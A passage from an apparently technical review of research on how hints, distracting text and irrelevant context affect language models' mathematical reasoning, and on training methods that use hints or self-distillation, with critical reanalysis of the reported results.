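| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.7% | 28.6% | 18.9% | 15.7% |

(The table omits an eleventh model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, because the published averages imply two very different scores for it with adversarial hints.)

Agrawal and colleagues describe the harm from adversarial hints as drastic. The average loss across the ten models was 3.9 points. With 700 problems, the rule of thumb gives a standard error of 1.5 to 1.9 points, so a change of less than 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. By this standard, five of the ten models clearly lost accuracy: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mathstral, DeepSeekMath and both versions of Llama 3.1.

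Random hints lowered scores by 7.4 points on average, but most of that loss comes from the two base models. Without them, the average loss is 3.0 points, and several of the individual losses are only just above two standard errors. The base version of Llama 3.1, whose score fell even with the right hint, lost 36 points with random ones. A prompt whose two halves don't match may have stopped it from working on the problem at all.

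Correct hints made Gemini 1.5 Flash more accurate, adversarial hints made it less accurate, and random hints had no clear effect. The model evidently used the hints and could ignore one about another topic, but plausible errors misled it, even though the same model had written the hints. GPT-4o mini gained 4 points from correct hints and lost none from adversarial or random ones, as one would expect from a model that judges hints correctly.

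Mistral 7B's results are harder to interpret. Its accuracy rose 9 points with correct hints and fell less than 1 point with adversarial ones. An adversarial hint can still name the right method, and the benefit of the method could have cancelled the harm of the error. The model's accuracy was also low without hints, so it had little room to fall.

### The most common theorems

A system that supplies theorems automatically will sometimes choose the wrong ones. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested a crude selection rule. Their test set, IneqMath, has 200 olympiad-level problems that ask for the best constant in an inequality or the correct sign between two expressions. For 40 of these, they put into the prompt the one or two theorems that occurred most often in their training problems, regardless of what the problem required.

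Adding theorems to the prompt lowered accuracy for Grok 3 mini, o3-mini and o4-mini but raised it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A solution counted as correct only if its answer was right and four language-model judges found no fault in its steps. Sheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models misapply the theorems or lose track of their own approach, while stronger models can use them.

Forty problems are too few to establish that difference. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, and the standard error for a model that scores 20% is about 6 points. Scores also differed by only a few problems when the team used solved examples chosen by the same rule. Grok 3 mini solved four problems alone, five with one example and one with two examples.

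By contrast, including the theorem that experts had attached to each problem in the prompt raised accuracy for every model tested, by up to 11 points for o3-mini. The comparison used 200 training problems, so an 11-point gain is at least three standard errors. Which theorem the prompt includes therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the two experiments used different problems.

Sheng and colleagues illustrate the harm with one problem, which they attribute to o3-mini in the text and to o4-mini in the displayed responses. For positive a, b and c, the model had to compare

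Σ (b + c)/√((a + b)(a + c)) with 2 Σ 2a/(2b + c),

where Σ adds the three terms produced by cycling through a, b and c. Without a theorem, the model stated a bound for each term and added the three bounds. After receiving the inequalities between the quadratic, arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, it checked only a = b = c = 1, where the two sides are 3 and 4. It then asserted that the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means proves the rest. Sheng and colleagues conclude that an irrelevant theorem made the model abandon a sound approach.

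The first approach was not sound, however. It relies on the claim that

(v + w)/√((u + v)(u + w)) < 2u/(2v + w) + 2u/(2w + v)

for all positive u, v and w. With u = 1 and v = w = 8, the left side is 16/9 and the right side is 1/6. Both responses also gave the correct final answer, that the first sum is always smaller. The theorem seems to have replaced a detailed but false proof with almost no proof, and Sheng and colleagues marked only the second as incorrect.

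### Irrelevant sentences and documents

Another way to test distraction is to add irrelevant information to the problem itself, as GSM-IC (2023) and GSM-NoOp (2024) did with grade-school word problems. For example, if a shop has three boxes of 12 pens and five of the pens are blue, it still has 36 pens. A model that uses every number in the problem might subtract 5 and answer 31.

Reasoning models are still vulnerable to such additions. *DAGGER* (2026) reports a test on Bangla word problems. With five worked examples in the prompt, distracting sentences lowered Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on one set from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models were more accurate overall but still lost 14 to 20 points, while writing about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most damaging sentences gave quantities for a person or object related to the one in the question. Llama 3 8B lost only 3 points on another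 set, but its accuracy before the distracting sentences were added was 26.4%. Some of these losses may reflect difficulty with Bangla, so they may not carry over to English.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on AIME 2025 with three kinds of distractor: a random document, a random conversation, and a text that a language model wrote to resemble the problem without helping to solve it.

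| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random conversation | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 56.0% | 46.2% | 47.3% | 45.2% |
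| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |

With only 30 problems, most of these losses are too small to be conclusive on their own, but accuracy fell in all 21 comparisons. Similar text did more harm than random text on average, though not consistently, and mostly because DeepSeek-R1 lost 35 points with it. Without any distractor, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 27 points below the 4-billion-parameter one, which raises a doubt about the setup.

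Lee and colleagues also sorted the distractors on all their tests by similarity to the question. The more similar the distractor, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. The researchers suggest that models examine a similar text to see whether it is useful. But the most similar group presumably contains mostly texts written to resemble the question, so the effect of similarity is hard to separate from the effects of those texts' other features.

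### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

Irrelevant text can also make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad problems with short answers. In one condition, they put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled "Old data", before the problem. They chose Shakespeare so that models would easily recognise the text as irrelevant and not spend effort on it.

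| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

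Across all five models, the more a model shortened its reasoning, the more accuracy it lost. The largest drops were in gpt-oss-120b, which used 51% fewer tokens and lost 10 points of accuracy. The smallest were in Gemini 3 Flash, which used 14% fewer tokens and lost 2.5 points. The three largest accuracy losses exceed two standard errors. An earlier, unrelated problem in the same conversation had a weaker effect, and Kimi K2's reasoning became slightly longer.

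The models did not seem confused about the task. In one response, Qwen3-32B briefly raised the possibility that a mathematics problem came from *Coriolanus*, rejected it and continued solving the problem. Responses were shorter mostly because the model wrote less after finding an answer. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen3-32B first stated a candidate answer after 698 tokens with Shakespeare in the prompt and after 797 without. It then wrote about 1,700 further tokens with Shakespeare and 2,600 without, so it did less checking when the prompt included Shakespeare.

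To test whether the surrounding text causes this directly, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of thought, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue from the same point with different prompts. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained no irrelevant text, and 46% of the time when it contained 16,000 tokens of it. It also wrote "wait" half as often with the irrelevant text. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the prompt.

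More checking recovered some of the lost accuracy. The researchers took chains of thought that the models had written with Shakespeare in the prompt and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare still in the prompt and to 71.8% without it, close to its 72.7% on the problem alone. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 69.3% even without Shakespeare, compared with 74.5% on the problem alone.

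Shorter reasoning is unlikely to fully explain the drop in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text, after which its reasoning on MATH problems was almost as long with Shakespeare in the prompt as without. Adding Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with a drop from 94.5% to 91.4% before the training.

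Mathematical text had a similar effect to Shakespeare. With lemmas and proofs for olympiad problems in place of the plays, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0%, and both reasoned slightly less. The lemmas were not chosen to suit each problem, so useful ones might still have raised accuracy. But the length of long help may do harm that its content has to outweigh. Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH by 18%.

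This may also explain why reasoning models became less accurate when given DeepSeek-R1's long solutions as worked examples. The models may have copied from closely matched problems, but the length of the examples might also have made them check their work less. Replacing each example with an equally long passage of Shakespeare would show how much of the loss in accuracy remains.

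## Hints used in training and what remains when they are removed

Help in a prompt normally affects a model's answers only while it is in the prompt. The effect can last if training with the help changes the model's weights, so researchers also give models hints during training and then test them on the problem alone. Comparing different kinds of help this way shows whether the model learns from the content of the help or just gets better at using what it already knows.

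### Why a problem with no successes teaches nothing

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common form of reinforcement learning in mathematics. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6 and that of each failure is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

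With G attempts and a chance p of success on each, the probability of getting both successes and failures is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

If a model solves a problem 50% of the time, eight attempts have a 99% chance of including both correct and incorrect answers. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 8%. A hint that raises the success rate can therefore produce a mix of answers for the model to learn from.

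*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B never solved 40.2% of its training problems during GRPO training, compared with 1.3% for Qwen3-4B. In the paper's method, a model whose attempts at a problem all fail turns a reference solution into a plan for itself, and makes the plan more detailed if it fails again. This reduced the share of problems that Llama never solved to 30.0%.

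### Learning to hint

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second model to write the hints:

1. The solver makes eight attempts at a problem. If any succeed, training proceeds as usual.
2. If all fail, the hint writer receives the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. Hints that reveal the answer or a key calculation incur a penalty.
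3. The solver makes eight attempts with each valid hint.
4. Each hint earns a reward for producing a mixture of successes and failures, reduced if the correct solutions depend heavily on the hint.
5. The attempts with the best hint replace the failed ones, and both models learn from their rewards.

The hint stays in the solver's prompt during the training update, so any benefit has to carry over to the prompt without it. Xia and colleagues contrast two hints for a solver that has failed to simplify an expression. The first, "Try factoring the left-hand side", suggests a step the solver could have thought of. The second gives the result of that step, x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3), so the solver gets practice only in the steps that follow.

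They measure this dependence as hint reliance, which for a correct solution τ is

ρ = log P(τ | problem and hint) − log P(τ | problem).

A solution's reliance on a hint is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the solution is with the hint as without it, so a solution that is 20 times as likely with the hint has a reliance of about 3. The chance of success without the hint is provably at least the chance with it multiplied by e^(−ρ), where ρ is the average reliance over correct solutions. If the solver succeeds 50% of the time with the hint and ρ is 3, it must have at least about a 2.5% chance of success without the hint.

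This inequality describes the solver before the update, so it doesn't show how much training will help. It also implies that a hint can't have both a large effect and low reliance. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 50% requires a reliance of at least ln 50, or 3.9. The penalty therefore favours modest hints that lead to solutions already within the solver's reach. Whether such hints teach more is an empirical question, and Xia and colleagues tested it by training a version without the penalty. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests without hints:

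| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Model's own hints (Liao and colleagues) | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| Learned hints, no reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Learned hints with reliance penalty | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Hints added about 3 points to GRPO's score, and the penalty accounted for about 1 of them. Each training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as with GRPO alone, and the table doesn't show what GRPO would score with that extra time. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its scores on the tests themselves, which tends to inflate all the trained scores.

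The penalty made hints shorter and less mathematical. In one problem, a segment AB of length 1 slides along the x-axis, and the solver has to find the path of the point where the line from (0, 1) to A meets the line from (1, 2) to B. The answer is y(x − 2) = −2. With the penalty, the hint was to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate it. Without the penalty, a 108-word hint set A = (a, 0) and B = (a + 1, 0) and specified which line equations to write. The solver succeeded in about one attempt in eight with the short hint and three in eight with the long one.

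The penalty does not reliably prevent leaks. In another problem, the task is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint includes a result "just above 25", and the answer is exactly 25, because the diagonal's square is 23² + 96 = 625.

Hints that give away part of the solution can also make training look more successful than it is. In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) found that with such hints, training rewards rose sharply while accuracy on 500 MATH problems stopped improving. On four mathematics tests without hints, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.9% after either plain GRPO or a method that reveals part of a solution, and 42.1% after GRPO with hints about strategy.

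### Whether the hint has to fit the problem

In the HiMath experiments, Tu and colleagues trained models on 105 three-part problems and tested them on the final questions of 46 others. During training, the hints were solutions to the first two questions. The reward also depended on how a language model rated the reasoning. All the scores below are without hints:

| Hints during training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
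|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.1% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| No hints | 11.7% | 19.6% | 32.9% |
| Another problem's solutions | 10.9% | 21.7% | 32.6% |
| Correct solutions, reversed and unlabelled | 15.2% | 26.1% | 41.3% |
| Solutions by o3-mini | 19.6% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| Correct solutions | 21.7% | 41.3% | 52.2% |

With correct solutions in its prompt, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only about 30% of the final questions, so the trained model did better without help. These two scores seem to come from different sets of problems, because the untrained model's unaided score was 20.7% in the earlier test. A model trained without hints scored 19.6%, so the hints account for most of the improvement.

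The hints also had to be for the problem being solved, since solutions to a different problem worked no better than no hints, even with the same format and length. For Qwen2.5 7B, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of correct solutions over no hints is 9.4 to 33.4 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Qwen2.5 7B solved 10 more problems with the two correct solutions, but only 3 more when the solutions were in reverse order and unlabelled. Tu and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the hierarchical structure, but this is hard to accept as an explanation because a model should be able to understand two short solutions in either order. With 46 test problems, some of the difference may be chance.

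The evidence from CORE is weaker. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-Math-7B on multiple-choice questions about algebra concepts. When every attempt at a question failed, one version of CORE added the concept's text to the prompt and replaced some of the failed attempts with new ones made with that prompt. A second version trained the model so that its predictions without the text matched those it made with the text.

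| Training | 140 textbook exercises | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.9% |
| Questions only | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Concept text after failures, new attempts | 52.1% | 70.9% |
| Concept text after failures, matched predictions | 55.7% | 71.0% |

Each score is based on the majority answer from 21 attempts, without the concept text in the prompt. Most of the average gain came from training on the questions, and the concept text added only about half a point. The 5-point advantage on the exercises amounts to only seven questions. Training with random GRPO rewards brought little improvement, so the gain from training on the questions depended on rewarding correct answers. But no control used an unrelated concept, so the small extra gain may not come from the concept's content.

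### A model that teaches itself

CORE's second version is close to a method called on-policy self-distillation, which uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student is given only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, is given the problem and some extra context, usually a reference solution. It calculates the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's solution, without writing anything itself. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

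Suppose the student has written "We should" and gives "factor" a 10% chance of coming next, while the teacher, which has seen a solution that uses factoring, gives it 50%. The student learns to make "factor" more likely. The student gets this guidance at every token, even if its solution ends in a wrong answer, so the method doesn't need any successful attempts.

The usual explanation is that the teacher passes on what it learned from the reference solution. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues tested this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (August 2026) by giving the teacher a worked example of a different problem, with a prompt stating that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. In another condition, the teacher saw the same algebra example throughout training, and in a further condition, that example contained an error that changed its answer.

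These results are for Qwen3-4B, tested with only the problem in the prompt. Qwen3 models can answer directly or use a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought first. Here both copies answered directly. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 23.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
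| The problem's own solution | 30.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Varying examples of other problems | 31.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| One fixed example | 35.8% | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| The fixed example with an error | 36.0% | 34.9% | 18.0% |
| The fixed example, made wordier | 33.9% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| The problem's answer only | 18.7% | 17.9% | 9.2% |
| Physics examples | 18.7% | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| The sum 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
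| Nothing | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Giving the teacher one unrelated example, even a faulty one, worked at least as well as giving it the correct solution to each problem. One example can't show how to solve thousands of different problems, so it must have changed the teacher's predictions in some other way. But using physics examples or "1 + 1" as the context lowered accuracy. The physics examples also made the answer format less reliable, so their subject may not be why accuracy fell.

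Each row comes from a single training run, and the scores depend heavily on details of the setup. When Ichihara and colleagues changed how they padded prompts to equal length, the score with varying examples on AIME 2024 rose from 31.5% to 41.1%, a larger change than most of the differences between useful contexts.

The last row is also odd. Without extra context, the teacher and student start out as the same model with the same information, so there should be almost nothing to learn, yet training nearly destroyed the model's ability. The loss function may be responsible. The method measures disagreement at each position as

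Σ p_T ln(p_T / p_S),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. A cap limits each token's contribution, and for Qwen3-4B it was one millionth. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 60% and 40%, and the student gives each 50%. Their contributions are 0.109 and −0.089. The cap replaces the first with a constant, so the student can reduce the total only by making the second token more likely, which moves it away from the teacher.

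If the cap works as *B-OPSD* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it for the same kind of training, small differences between the two copies could grow instead of shrinking. That would explain the collapse. It would also mean that the 4B student did not simply imitate its teacher, so its gains would be weak evidence about what a model learns from a worked example.

### Information or behaviour

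The results for Qwen3-1.7B avoid most of this difficulty because the cap was 50,000 times higher. The student answered directly, while the teacher and the final tests used thinking mode. Average accuracy on the three exams rose from 36.9% to 40.5% when the teacher saw the problem's own solution, to 41.2% when it saw other problems' solutions, and to 41.0% when it saw no extra context. The difference between direct answering and thinking mode was apparently enough to produce the whole gain.

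A larger experiment had mostly similar results. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained the same model with the same combination of modes and tested it on 384 problems. Its accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the teacher had no extra context, 1.7 when the teacher was given another problem's answer and 3.1 when it was given a polished solution. The solution's 1.3-point advantage over no extra context (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4) is not significant after correction for testing six kinds of context. For SmolLM3-3B, a full chain of thought added 2.0 points over no context after 50 training steps. By step 100, that model was less accurate than it had been before training, whichever context was used.

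The gains seem to come mainly from making existing abilities easier to use. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiment, the 1.7B model had failed all 48 attempts at each of 22 exam problems. After training with any of three contexts, it produced only three correct answers in another 1,056 attempts at those problems.

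If the context mainly changes behaviour, a short description of the problem might work as well as a solution. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared reference solutions averaging 657 tokens with an 18-token note that gave only the area of mathematics and the type of object involved. For Qwen3-4B, average peak accuracy on three exams was 64.6% with the note and 63.4% with the solution. For Qwen3-8B, it was 67.2% with the note and 66.7% with the solution, while for Qwen3-1.7B the solution was 0.3 points better. Xu and colleagues had the model write its own notes on useful principles and likely mistakes without seeing a solution, and results with these notes were 0.6 to 2.0 points better than with reference solutions. When the note writer also saw the solution, the 1.7B model scored the same on AIME 2024 and 0.3 points higher on HMMT.

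These findings are compatible with the HiMath result that hints must fit the problem, because the two kinds of training use context differently. In reinforcement learning, a hint has to lead to a correct solution of the problem being attempted. A hint written for another problem rarely does, so all the attempts still fail and the model learns nothing. In self-distillation, the teacher guides every token whether or not the solution is correct, so any context that improves the teacher's general approach may be enough.

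Even when a model needs a hint's content during training, it may learn something more general from it. After training on HiMath with o3-mini's solutions as hints, Qwen2.5 7B scored 84.5% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% after training without hints and 78.2% after training with hints from a different problem. Solutions to 105 unfamiliar problems probably contained few facts that MATH requires. More likely, the successes they made possible reinforced habits that are useful on other problems.

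Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) observed such a habit directly in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*. A larger model wrote solutions to competition problems. When a solution went wrong, a tutor model with a reference solution cut it back to the last useful step and inserted a hint in the larger model's style. Qwen3-4B then learned to imitate the finished solutions, including those that needed no hint. When tested without hints, it wrote similar hints for itself at difficult points and then tried riskier steps, unlike a copy trained on solutions written without the tutor.

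Writing the solutions with the tutor also raised the trained model's accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 60.6% to 64.4%, but the hints don't account for all of that gain. Of the 2,130 finished solutions, 1,362 contained a hint and 768 had needed none. Training on all 2,130 gave 61.5% accuracy, and the rest of the gain came after the researchers removed 121 solutions that were badly compressed or otherwise faulty.
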